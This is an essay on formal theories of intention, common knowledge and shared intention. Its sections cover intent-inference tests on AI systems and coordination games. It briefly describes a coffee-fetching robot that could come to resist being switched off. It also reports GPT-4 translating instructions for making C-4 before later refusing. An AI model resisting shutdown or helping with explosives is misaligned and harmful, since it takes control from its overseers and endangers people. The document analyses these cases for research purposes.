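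"What did he do it for?" often means "What did he do this for, rather than that?", so it seems right for the answer to depend on which alternative his action is compared with. But then two observers can agree about every fact of the case and still disagree about what the man intended, because one of them thinks he should have saved Tom and Jim.

### Outcomes beyond the agent's influence

Suppose a surgeon operates on a patient who would otherwise die, and the patient dies anyway. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add two conditions for intending a particular outcome, beyond intending to affect the variable. The agent must have thought the outcome possible, and no other possible value of the variable can have a higher expected utility.

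Ward and colleagues found a flaw in the last condition. Consider an algorithm that recommends videos and scores points when people watch. People watch if the video suits their taste or is addictive. Suppose the algorithm scores highest when someone falls asleep with the app running, which happens occasionally. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends people to "watch" only when they are asleep, because that is its best possible outcome. But it can't put anyone to sleep, and it chose its videos to get people who were awake to watch.

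Ward and colleagues' own definition guarantees outcomes only in particular settings. Suppose that an agent follows policy π. It intentionally causes the outcomes O in setting e if there is a set of variables Y that includes O, a group of settings for each variable in Y (with e in the groups for O), and an alternative policy π′, such that

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with each variable in Y fixed as under π in its group of settings)

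and no smaller set of variables or smaller group of settings will do.

Suppose a surgeon's operation would save the patient in three of ten equally likely settings, and the patient would always die without it. Survival is worth 10 and operating subtracts 0.5, so operating has an expected value of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, while not operating is worth 0. If survival were guaranteed in the three settings where the operation succeeds, not operating would be worth 3, which is at least as good as operating. Guaranteeing it in only two would make not operating worth 2, which is too little. The surgeon therefore intends to cause survival in all three settings. In the other seven, the patient dies either way, so guaranteeing death there changes nothing and the minimality condition excludes it. The surgeon therefore does not intend the patient's death, even though it is the more likely result.

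Ward and colleagues proved that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision was an actual cause of that outcome according to its own model of the world. An agent therefore can't intentionally cause something it believes it can't influence, which resolves the sleeping viewer example.

### What the diagram alone can rule out

We can rule out some intentions without any numbers. Ward and colleagues showed that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision to the outcome and on to the agent's utility. In the original story, no arrow leads from Alice's car to anything Bob cares about, so he can't have intended to destroy it.

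They also proved a converse, that for any diagram with such a path, there are some equations and probabilities under which the agent intends the outcome. But the path doesn't prove intention in a given case. For example, if Bob is fond of Alice and the loss of her car lowers his utility by 2, the diagram gains an arrow from C to U. Burning the garage is then worth 7, and refraining with the car destroyed is worth −2, so he still doesn't intend the damage.

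The same pattern of arrows determines when an agent could have an "instrumental control incentive". Earlier work by Tom Everitt and others uses this term for cases where an agent would gain or lose by controlling a variable separately from its other effects. In Ward and colleagues' example, a robot has to fetch coffee, which it can do only if it gets beans, works the espresso machine and isn't switched off first. All three lie on a path from its decisions to the coffee, so a designer can see from the diagram that the robot may come to resist being switched off, although nobody gave it that goal.

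### Inferring intentions from behaviour

All these definitions use the agent's beliefs and utilities, which an observer rarely knows. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition based only on behaviour. Under this definition, the agent intended a set of outcomes, again as small as possible, if it changes its policy when the observer guarantees those outcomes.

They proved that the two definitions agree under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it chooses the best policy under every possible intervention, and it must depart from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so. If a guarantee makes the alternative better, an optimal agent will switch to it, and if the original policy is still better, it won't. The second condition covers ties, where an optimal agent might otherwise keep its original policy without gaining from it.

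No real system is optimal under every intervention, but Ward and colleagues think the behavioural test is still useful. They apply it to earlier experiments with programs that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin, normally at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of a program trained on such levels, the program ignored it and went on to the end, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A program trained with coins in many places changed course to take the coin, so by this test only the second program intended to get it.

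Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin, and the model tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, the model advises him to take the aspirin if he isn't allergic. They take this change as evidence that the model had intended to make him seek help. In another test, they told the model to get the user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user said the word. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting.

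The apple is an important control because anything a user adds to a prompt may change a model's answer. An observer has to show that the guarantee made the difference, not just the extra words. One of the paper's own examples shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives.

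Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the name may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. A further test could have the user name C-4 without guaranteeing anything, for example by writing that he had never heard of it. If the model still refused, the guarantee would not explain the refusal. These tests are demonstrations with single conversations, so they don't show how often the model would respond the same way.

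Even a clear result doesn't show where an aim came from. GPT-4 wanted the user to say "banana" because its instructions told it to. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports that experiments can show that an objective drives a model's deception, but that none of the experimental designs it tested could show that the objective was the model's own. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) looks instead at the designers' intentions, and counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture. That is a reasonable way to assess the designers, but it can't replace a test of the system. The people who trained the first CoinRun program wanted it to get the coin, but it learned a different goal.

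### What the law would add

Ashton drew up twelve requirements for a definition of intention that courts could apply to algorithms. Many of them fit Ward and colleagues' definition well. The agent must have had a choice and must have foreseen that its action could cause the result. A result can be intended even if it was unlikely. Intention depends on the agent's own view of the facts, and the means necessary to achieve an intended result also count as intended.

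Intention must also not depend on success. An assassin who misses hasn't intentionally caused a death in the actual setting. But she chose her policy for the sake of the settings in which the bullet hits, and a court can judge her on that.

The main conflict is over side effects. Ashton uses an example from the Law Commission, which reviews English law. A man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill anyone but knows that everyone on board will die if it explodes. Under the 2015 and 2018 definitions, he intends the payout but not the deaths, as he claims. Ashton accepts this account of direct intent, but a legal system that recognized only direct intent would let people excuse almost any harm as a by-product.

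The companion paper therefore adds oblique intent as a separate category. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability is above some threshold, given either the action or the intended result. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of going off, where the deaths are unlikely given the action but certain if the plane blows up as planned. By the same rule, Bob obliquely intends to destroy Alice's car.

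This rule needs no information about what the agent values, so an observer can apply it with much less evidence. However, it also counts trivial effects as obliquely intended. Ashton notes that the bomber's only alternative was to go shopping, so he also obliquely intends not to go shopping.

A more serious problem is that Ashton's definition of *direct* intent, read literally, makes nearly every foreseen side effect directly intended and leaves almost nothing for oblique intent to cover. So that the definition can be used when nobody knows what an agent was aiming at, it lets a court infer that the agent aimed at a result if some other action was less likely to cause it. Ashton defends this as what courts do when someone fires a loaded gun at a person's head. But by the same test, the destruction of Alice's car was directly intended, because refraining was less likely to destroy it, and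 so were the passengers' deaths, because leaving the bomb at home was less likely to kill them.

Ward and colleagues' definition is better for predicting what an agent will do next, while Ashton's oblique intent is better for identifying the harms the agent was prepared to cause.

### Effects that always occur together

None of these definitions is generally accepted. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) cites a leading textbook on multi-agent systems that calls the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell". The disagreements are clearest in a few kinds of hard cases.

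Whenever Bob burns a garage, the car inside burns and the insurer pays. A record of a hundred such fires would look the same whether the car's burning was a side effect or the insurer's condition for paying. We can separate the two cases in the model by fixing one variable at a time, but with real fires someone would have to move the car out first and see whether the insurer still pays.

An observer can't always predict what an agent will do after an intervention. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the effects of both on its usual patients. They construct two causal models that agree on all those predictions but disagree once a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one value. In the first model, treatment 1 then works for 80% of patients and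 treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 0 works for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. The AI's past behaviour fits both models, so an observer can't tell from it which treatment the AI will now prefer.

Bellot and colleagues show that past behaviour can sometimes rule out a choice in new circumstances, especially if those circumstances were already common in the data. When it can't, the observer has to create those circumstances and watch what the agent does.

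*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) uses logic to handle linked effects. In many older systems, an agent who intends one thing automatically intends whatever follows from it. The paper's system drops several of the rules that lead to this, so an agent can intend something without intending its side effects. It doesn't yet include the agent's beliefs, which matter a great deal in the next kind of case.

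### Agents with false beliefs

Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him in this way.

Both definitions get this right by using Louis's own model, in which the pedestrian and the uncle are different people. Louis would have preferred not to hit a pedestrian. An observer who used the true model, in which one variable represents both the pedestrian and the uncle, would conclude that Louis's plan had succeeded.

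The law also judges people on the facts as they believed them to be. Ashton describes a would-be plane bomber whose supplier was an undercover police officer and whose bomb could never have exploded. The bomber's intentions are the same as if the bomb had been real. This matters for machines because a program may learn a badly mistaken picture of the world, and a plan that can't work may still reveal its goal.

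### Habits and mistakes

Suppose a man makes a pot of coffee every morning. One day he sees that his flatmate has already made one, but he is half asleep and makes another. He doesn't intend to have coffee according to the behavioural test, because he acted the same way when coffee was guaranteed. He does intend it according to the subjective test, provided we know from other evidence what he wants. The theorem that the two tests agree doesn't apply to him because he isn't an optimal agent.

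The subjective definitions also have trouble with weakness of will. Suppose someone lights a cigarette for a pleasure he values at 2, despite harm to his health that he weighs at 5. Not smoking is already better by his own standards, so the inequality holds without guaranteeing any outcome. The smallest set that satisfies it is therefore empty, and no outcome counts as intended, not even the pleasure. Smoking isn't an intended *action* either under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate definition, which requires an intended action to be at least as good as every alternative.

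A graded measure copes better with agents that are merely imperfect. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, ask how close an agent came to doing everything it could to bring an event about. If P is the probability of the event under the agent's policy, and Pmax and Pmin are the highest and lowest probabilities it could have achieved, then

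intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

The gap Pmax − Pmin is the agent's scope of agency. Suppose a self-driving car could have made the probability of hitting a pedestrian as low as 10% or as high as 90%, and its policy made it 80%. The quotient is (0.8 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.88, which is strong evidence against the car. If the road was so icy that the lowest possible probability was 78%, the scope is only 0.12, and the collision is only weak evidence about the car's policy. In unclear cases, Cano Córdoba and colleagues generate similar scenarios, for example with a slower car or a pedestrian who is visible earlier, and combine the results.

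The measure alone doesn't separate aims from side effects. Bob did everything possible to get the payout, which also meant doing everything possible to destroy Alice's car, so both outcomes score 1. The extra scenarios could separate the two. If Alice parks down the street and Bob burns only his garage, his score for the car falls to 0.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, also propose a graded score, but theirs wouldn't show which effects an AI system intended. Evaluators would rate the system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, and average the five ratings. A high score could justify closer supervision. They haven't yet tested the scheme on real systems.

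### Who chooses the variables

On the 2015 model, an agent who diverts the trolley onto the loop intends to hit the man but not to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that this verdict depends on using separate variables for the hit and the death. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends the death. This is another form of the closeness problem, and the mathematics doesn't solve it. They suggest using a single variable if the agent can't imagine one event without the other.

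An observer can also go wrong by leaving a variable out. Suppose a student studies because she wants good grades, worth 10 to her, and the job they will lead to, also worth 10. Studying itself is worth −1, so she gets 19 in total. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20, so the grades pass the test on their own. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10, which is less than 19. The pair isn't minimal, because the grades are enough without the job. So she apparently didn't intend to get the job. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same answer, since there is only one setting.

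Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her and attaching the 10 points to that instead. Guaranteeing both the accomplishment and the job is then enough, but guaranteeing only one is not, so she intends both. The new model is more accurate because it separates the grades as a means from what she enjoys about them. But an observer could not have learned from the definition that the first model was wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner changed the model because they already knew that a student like this is studying to get a job.

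## Why coordination depends on common knowledge of purposes

Ann and Bob are standing at opposite ends of a heavy table. If they lift it together, each gains 3. If one of them lifts alone, the table stays where it is and the lifter strains their back, which costs 2. Standing back is worth 0 whatever the other does. If q is the probability that Bob lifts, then lifting is worth

3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2

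to Ann. This is positive only if q is more than 0.4, and the same goes for Bob.

Unlike an observer, who can revise his opinion of Bob's goal later, Ann has to act on hers now, while Bob is trying to work out what she wants. Suppose she is 80% sure that he wants the table moved. He will lift only if he wants it moved and thinks she will probably lift too, and Ann faces the same decision. She thinks there is a 45% chance that he has realised she wants the table moved. She therefore puts the chance that he lifts at 0.8 × 0.45, or 0.36, at most, and doesn't lift. If Bob reasons in the same way, the table doesn't move, although both want it moved and each thinks the other probably does.

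If Ann raised the 45% to 90%, the product would be 0.72 and she might lift. But even if Bob knows what she wants, he may still wonder whether she knows what he wants, and this doubt could lower the figure again.

### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who have each heard privately that their teacher will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows. If one of them says it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge.

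Saying aloud what everybody knows can change what people do. In a version of an old puzzle, Cathy and Mark both have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, and that he will keep ringing a bell until anyone who is messy has wiped their face. Nobody moves at the first ring, but both reach for a napkin at the second. Cathy has reasoned that if her face were clean, Mark would have known that the cook meant him and wiped his face at the first ring.

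Both of them could already see that someone was messy, but they still learned something from the cook. The economist Robert Aumann's 1976 definition of common knowledge shows what they learned. We first list the possible states of the world.

| State | Cathy | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Clean | Clean |
| 2 | Messy | Clean |
| 3 | Clean | Messy |
| 4 | Messy | Messy |

We then partition the states for each person by grouping the ones that person can't tell apart. Cathy sees only Mark's face, so her groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Mark's are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every state we can reach from the actual one in any number of steps, where each step is between two states that at least one person can't tell apart.

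The actual state is 4. Cathy can't rule out 3, and in state 3 Mark couldn't rule out 1, in which nobody is messy. So before the announcement, Cathy can't be sure that Mark knows anyone is messy. The cook would not have made his announcement in state 1, so hearing it removes that state from both partitions. We can now reach only states 2 and 3 from state 4, and someone is messy in all three. Nobody moves at the first ring, which rules out 2 and 3 as well.

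### How a public event produces the endless series

Nobody can think through an infinite list of thoughts about thoughts. The philosopher David Lewis dealt with this in *Convention* (1969) by asking what people have reason to believe, even if they never come to believe it.

Suppose that a host asks Ann and Bob, who are standing together, to move the table, and both say they'd be glad to. On Lewis's account, their willingness becomes common knowledge if four things are true:

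- Each has reason to believe that this exchange took place.
- The exchange gives each of them reason to believe that the other also has reason to believe it took place.
- It gives each of them reason to believe that both are willing.
- Each has reason to believe that the other draws the same conclusions from the same evidence.

Ann therefore has reason to believe that both are willing. Since Bob heard the same exchange and reasons as she does, she also has reason to believe that he has reason to believe it. Bob can work out the same about her, and she can work out that he can. Every further level follows from the same four conditions, so Lewis thought of the series as a chain of implications rather than steps in anyone's reasoning. Having infinitely many beliefs in this sense isn't strange. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, points out that he knows there aren't exactly seven unicorns,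 or exactly eight, and so on for every number.

Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", because what people have common reason to believe may be false. For example, Bob may have said he'd be glad to help only because the host was watching. The series also doesn't start if Ann thinks Bob didn't hear the question or took it as a joke.

### Generals and messengers

In the coordinated-attack problem, two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but if one attacks alone, the enemy will destroy his army. They can communicate only by messengers, who may not get through. The first general sends word to attack at dawn. He won't attack unless he knows the message arrived, so the second general sends back a confirmation. Now the second general doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and he worries that the first will stay in camp without it.

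No number of confirmations solves this if the generals insist on never attacking alone. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough for both to attack, and take the smallest such number. The general who sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he will attack either way. The other general must then attack either way too, or he would sometimes leave the first to fight alone. So the last message wasn't needed, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses later proved a general version for networks of computers.

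### The email game

Unlike most people, the generals demand certainty. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that the problem remains even when players are willing to take risks and messages rarely go missing.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, Lizzi and Joanna want to have dinner at the branch of a restaurant where their favourite chef, Aldo, is working that day. There is a 51% chance that he is at branch A and a 49% chance that he is at branch B. Meeting where he is working is worth 2 to each of them, and meeting at the other branch is worth 0. Anyone who turns up alone gets 0 at A and −4 at B, where she has to pay for the hotel's parking.

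Only Lizzi finds out where Aldo is. If he is at B, her computer emails Joanna's, and each computer automatically confirms every message it receives. If each message has a 1% chance of going missing, the computers will send 100 messages on average before the exchange stops. If a player knows that Aldo is at B, going there is worthwhile only if the chance q that her friend goes there is more than two thirds, since 2q − 4(1 − q) has to be positive.

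1. If Aldo is at A, Lizzi has nothing to gain by going to B, so she goes to A.
2. If Joanna receives no message, Aldo is almost certainly at A and so is Lizzi. Joanna goes to A.
3. Suppose Lizzi has sent the first message and received no confirmation. Either her message went missing, which had a 1% chance, or it arrived and Joanna's confirmation went missing, which had a 0.99% chance. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, and in that case Joanna goes to A. The chance that Joanna goes to B is therefore at most 49.7%, which isn't enough. Lizzi goes to A, although she knows that Aldo is at B.
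4. Suppose Joanna has received the first message but no reply to her confirmation. It is slightly more likely that her confirmation went missing than that the reply did. If it did, Lizzi is in the position described in step 3 and goes to A. So Joanna goes to A too.
5. The same calculation applies to a Lizzi who has received one confirmation, then to a Joanna who has received two messages, and so on.

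However many messages arrive, both women go to the branch where Aldo isn't, as if they had never communicated. After 17 confirmations, each knows a lot about what the other knows, and most people would expect them both to go to B. Rubinstein agreed that the result was counterintuitive.

Aumann's definition explains why the confirmations never produce common knowledge. Neither player can tell whether the last message she sent arrived, so she can't distinguish the actual number of messages from a number one higher or lower. The states that the players can't tell apart form a chain back to the state in which Aldo is at A and nobody has sent anything. An extra confirmation lengthens the chain without breaking it. A telephone call would break it, because Joanna couldn't hear Lizzi's news without Lizzi hearing her answer.

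### When nearly common knowledge is enough

Cutting off the series after many levels may therefore be no better than having no shared knowledge at all. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) keeps every level but requires less than certainty at each. Someone p-believes a statement if they give it a probability of at least p. The statement is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on.

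We can check for common p-belief without going through infinitely many levels. We look for an event to which everyone assigns probability at least p whenever it happens. Any claim that everyone p-believes whenever that event happens is then common p-belief.

Suppose the host calls to Ann and Bob across a noisy room. Each has a 90% chance of hearing the request and an 80% chance of being willing to help, and these chances are all independent. If Ann has heard and is willing, she assigns a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 that the same is true of Bob, and likewise for Bob about Ann. So whenever both have heard and are willing, that fact is common 0.72-belief between them. If everyone who hears and is willing lifts, each of them has a 72% chance that the other lifts too, and the expected payoff from lifting is 5 × 0.72 − 2 = 1.6.

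Unlike at the start, Ann's doubts about what Bob thinks of her don't lower the 72% further, because if Bob has heard the request and is willing, he will be exactly as confident as she is. If people were willing only 40% of the time, the figure would be 36%, and neither should lift even after hearing the request clearly.

The same idea implies, oddly, that Lizzi and Joanna should turn off the confirmations. With them off, Lizzi's computer sends one message and gets no reply, so Lizzi is 99% sure that Joanna received it, and Joanna is certain if it arrives. Both can then go to B, since 99% is well above two thirds. With confirmations on, Lizzi usually learns more, but a missing reply makes her suspect that her own message was lost, and Joanna has to allow for that suspicion.

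How close people must get to common knowledge depends on what they risk. Suppose Ann and Bob used the same kind of email system, and only Ann knew whether the table needed moving. If Ann received no confirmation, she would still give a 49.7% chance that Bob had her message. That is too low for the restaurant but high enough for the table, so she can lift, and Bob can safely lift once he gets a single message. If lifting alone meant a loss of 4 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to four sevenths, or about 57%, and by the reasoning in the email game, neither would lift.

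One half is the dividing line in a more general result, which Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, takes from earlier work with Atsushi Kajii. Take an event with two parts, each of which one of the two people knows about, such as "Ann wants the table moved and Bob does too". If the event has probability P, and r is less than one half, then the probability that it is common r-belief is at least

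1 − (1 − P) × (1 − r) / (1 − 2r)

When r is 0.4, the borderline for lifting, this comes to 1 − 3(1 − P). If Ann and Bob both want the table moved on 95% of occasions, then on at least 85% of occasions it is common 0.4-belief that they do, however incomplete their information about each other is. This guarantee assumes that they started with the same probabilities. It no longer holds once r reaches one half, and Morris gives an example of an event that is almost always true but never common r-belief.

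So people who often share a purpose, and who lose little if others don't do their part, can coordinate despite poor communication, but a general who will lose his army if he attacks alone needs something much closer to common knowledge.

### Experiments on levels of knowledge

In the laboratory, people treat public information very differently from a chain of private messages. Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested this in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), in which people played the part of merchants. The four experiments involved 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes a version in which the participant is a baker who can make hot dog buns. This pays off only if a butcher makes hot dogs, which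 he will do only if the day's price is high enough. The researchers varied what the baker knew about the butcher's knowledge:

- With private knowledge, a messenger told the baker the price but didn't tell the butcher.
- With shared knowledge, the messenger told both of them, but the butcher didn't know that the baker knew.
- With a further level of shared knowledge, the butcher also knew that the messenger would tell the baker the price. He didn't know that the baker would hear about their conversation.
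- With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

About 10% of participants made the buns when they had private knowledge, and just under half did when they had shared knowledge of either kind. More people took the risk with the loudspeaker than with private knowledge or the messenger's reports to both merchants. Thomas and colleagues concluded that people treat common knowledge as a separate category, not just as a large amount of shared knowledge.

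Unlike Rubinstein's players, who would have ignored the messenger, nearly half the bakers risked coordinating on shared knowledge, as we would expect if people differ in how much risk they accept or in how much they trust a butcher to do the obvious thing. The experiments don't show whether the loudspeaker made people think about what the butcher knew. It might have prompted them directly to coordinate, as corals release their eggs and sperm at the full moon without thinking about one another.

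De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, raised this objection to the earlier work and tried to answer it by asking people about the knowledge itself. In their first study, 60 people read stories about two neighbours, Edward and Sally. In one version, the two are chatting in their garden when a car crashes in front of them. In another, Sally's roommate tells her about the crash and that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know that she has heard. Participants rated how certain they were that Edward was thinking each of several thoughts, from "a car crash just happened" to sentences with six layers of one person knowing what the other knows.

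When Edward and Sally had seen the crash together, the average confidence rating was 87.7 out of 100 for the crash itself. It dropped to 76.2 for thoughts with two layers, then hardly changed for four layers (74.1) and six (72.5). The researchers also asked whether Edward would be justified in believing a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could follow. When the crash was public, 63.3% of participants thought so, compared with 23.3% when only Sally knew that both of them knew.

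In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two library guards noticing some spilled coffee. This time 89.5% accepted the 18-layer sentence when the guards had seen each other looking, and 17.5% accepted it when neither could see the other. No layered belief is justified in the second case, so people sometimes credit others with more shared knowledge than they have. Two of the researchers made the same mistake when they designed a question that assumed Edward's knowledge went one layer deeper than it did, and the third researcher noticed the error.

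These studies are small, and agreeing that a belief is justified isn't the same as risking anything on it. Still, they support Lewis's account better than the idea that people reason through the levels one by one. Someone who did that would have lost confidence steadily with each level and had no opinion about the eighteenth.

Pinker's book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* (2025) applies the idea to money, political power and much of everyday conversation. In an interview with Social Science Space, he gives the example of a bank run. People may take out their savings even if they don't believe the bank is in trouble, because they fear others will think it is, or that others will fear the same about still others. The bank then fails. A public event can therefore coordinate people on an outcome none of them wanted.

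### Whether people ever have common knowledge

Lederman argues that common knowledge may not exist, even in the clearest cases. He imagines two contestants in a game show, Roman and Columba, who reason perfectly and can see each other. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall, then replace it with another boat. If the second mast is taller and both press a button, each wins $1,000. If only one presses, or the mast isn't taller, anyone who pressed loses $100. The second mast is 300 cm tall, so it seems to be common knowledge that they should press.

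People's perception of height varies slightly, and Lederman supposes that two masts have to differ by about 3% before people can reliably tell which is taller. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, for all he knows it looks 3% shorter to Columba, at 291 cm. If it did look 291 cm tall to her, for all she knew it would look another 3% shorter to Roman. After 37 such steps, the height is below 100 cm. So at some level of "he knows that she knows that he knows", the contestants no longer know that the mast is taller than the first one, and so this isn't common knowledge.

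Similar steps can change a boat's width and colour as well as its height, until the contestants' common knowledge no longer rules out that it is a piece of canvas on a pole. They can also turn a spoken announcement gradually into a grunt. Lederman suspects that the argument works against common knowledge of any fact, though he accepts that it needs strong assumptions about how much the contestants know about each other's eyesight.

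One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Immerman (2021), is that a gap breaks the chain. If both contestants know that someone has stolen every boat with a mast between 100 and 300 cm, neither has to consider a mast of 291 cm, so the steps never start. Immerman thinks people know of such gaps quite often. The reply works well for things that come in distinct kinds, such as whether a traffic light is red or green, but is less convincing for a mast that could have been any height.

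Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, rejects the definition that the argument relies on, in which the endless series is what makes knowledge common. On her account, a group has common knowledge when its members are united in a single state of mind, which they reach through signals such as eye contact. This fits the experience of catching someone's eye. But the series let us calculate what people should do, and a different definition would need another way to explain why Lizzi and Joanna fail.

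Lederman himself thinks we don't need common knowledge to explain coordination. Roman should press if he expects Columba to press, and he can expect this because people in similar situations usually do what is obviously best for everyone. Most of us can work an unfamiliar doorknob for a similar reason. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017), Lederman also argues that the generals and the email players fail to coordinate only because the models assume common knowledge that everyone is rational.

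The restaurant example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose 40% of people will go to B as soon as they know Aldo is there, without worrying about parking. Joanna has received Lizzi's message but no reply to her confirmation. There is a 50.3% chance that Lizzi never got the confirmation, but even then there is a 40% chance that she is one of the people who don't worry. If Lizzi did get it, suppose she goes to B. The total chance of finding her there is about 70%, which is just enough for Joanna to go too. From that point on, players who do worry about parking can also go to B, because enough others will go without worrying.

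A seemingly simpler reply to the sceptic uses common p-belief. Roman stands to win $1,000 and lose $100, so he needs only a 1 in 11 chance that Columba will press, and small differences in eyesight hardly affect that chance. Lederman objects that the theorems about common p-belief assume that people are certain of the rules and of each other's rationality, certain that the others are certain, and so on. If his argument is right, they don't have that certainty either.

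This is a fair criticism of the theorems, but it doesn't stop Ann from lifting the table. She needs to believe that Bob is more than 40% likely to lift, and that belief can come from a theorem or from having moved furniture before. The sceptic still has to explain why a loudspeaker makes a difference. Past experience can explain it only if people have learned to expect more cooperation after public announcements. If so, they presumably found more cooperation in those cases partly because everyone could see that everyone had heard.

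### Purposes, facts and conventions

Ann and Bob can have common knowledge that the table is blocking the door without either knowing what the other wants to do about it. Bob may want the door blocked, for example. To act together, they need to know about each other's purposes as well as about the table.

A model of revolt by the political scientist Michael Chwe shows how much coordination can depend on who talks to whom. Four people would each join a revolt if at least three took part, counting themselves. People who talk to each other know whether the other is willing, and everyone knows who talks to whom. First suppose that the four form a square and each talks only to the two people next to them. One person knows that she and both her neighbours are willing, which makes three. But she doesn't know whether the person opposite is willing, and neither neighbour knows whether the other is.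 If the person opposite were unwilling, each neighbour would know of only two willing people, including themselves, and would be too unsure to join. She can't rule this out, so she stays at home, and the others do the same for the same reason.

Now suppose that three of them all talk to each other and the fourth talks to only one of the three. Four pairs still talk, but the three now have common knowledge that they are all willing, so they revolt. In the square, everyone knew that enough people were willing, but nobody knew that anyone else knew it.

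Knowing each other's purposes helps two people coordinate only if the purposes fit together. In an example from David Hume, two farmers have corn that ripens at different times, and each will lose part of the crop without the other's help. Once the first farmer has brought in his harvest, he has nothing to gain by helping the second with hers. Both know this, so the second farmer doesn't help him, and both lose corn. She would have helped if she had wrongly believed that he meant to repay her. Lifting the table is different because Ann's best choice is to keep lifting as long as Bob does.

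A convention, in Lewis's sense, is a regular way of solving a coordination problem that people follow because it is common knowledge that they all prefer to follow it if the others do. Driving on the right is a convention among drivers who are mostly going to different places. They need to know that the others want to avoid a crash, but not why anyone is on the road. By contrast, the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a couple who lose each other in a department store and have common knowledge that they want to meet, but no convention about where to go. Each has to guess which place will seem obvious to both.

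Even a convention involves some knowledge of purpose. If each of the couple went to the second floor because they believed the other always wandered there without thinking, they would meet, but Lewis wouldn't call it a convention. He required each person to be trying to coordinate and to believe correctly that the other is too.

Even if it is common knowledge that Ann and Bob both want the table moved, they may not lift it. If Ann expects Bob to stand back, she should stand back too, and the same goes for Bob. Lederman makes the same point about the sailboat, where everyone might refrain from pressing even if the prizes, the height of the mast and everyone's rationality were common knowledge. Ann and Bob each have to go from wanting the table moved to intending to lift it now, and expect the other to do the same, which people moving furniture usually manage by counting to three.

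## How much agents must know of each other's intentions to act together

Two friends are walking down Fifth Avenue, and a stranger happens to be walking beside them at the same speed. All three adjust their pace to avoid collisions, and each can see the others doing so, but only the friends are walking together. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, adapts this example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert to ask what the friends share with each other but not with the stranger.

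Two friends walking down a street together have a shared intention, the state of two or more agents who intend to do something together. A stranger walking beside them may not share it, even if all three have common knowledge of where each of them is going and that each is doing what suits them best given what the others do. The stranger might be hoping for a chance to rob one of the friends. He expects them all to carry on down the street, but he isn't trying to bring that about. Philosophers disagree about what a shared intention consists of and how much each partner has to know about the other's mind.

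### Interlocking intentions

Bratman explains shared intention in terms of ordinary intentions, which give an agent problems to solve and rule out conflicting plans. Three of his seven conditions for shared intention concern what each participant intends.

| What each friend intends | A case this excludes |
| --- | --- |
| That they both walk down the street | The stranger, who expects this but doesn't intend it |
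| That they do so partly because the other intends it too | Two gangsters who each plan to drag the other along by force |
| That their detailed plans fit together | Someone who wants to go to New York with a friend and plans to trick him into taking the train when he means to drive |

"Walk" here means only moving at a similar pace without colliding, which the stranger does too. If it meant "walk together", the definition would be circular.

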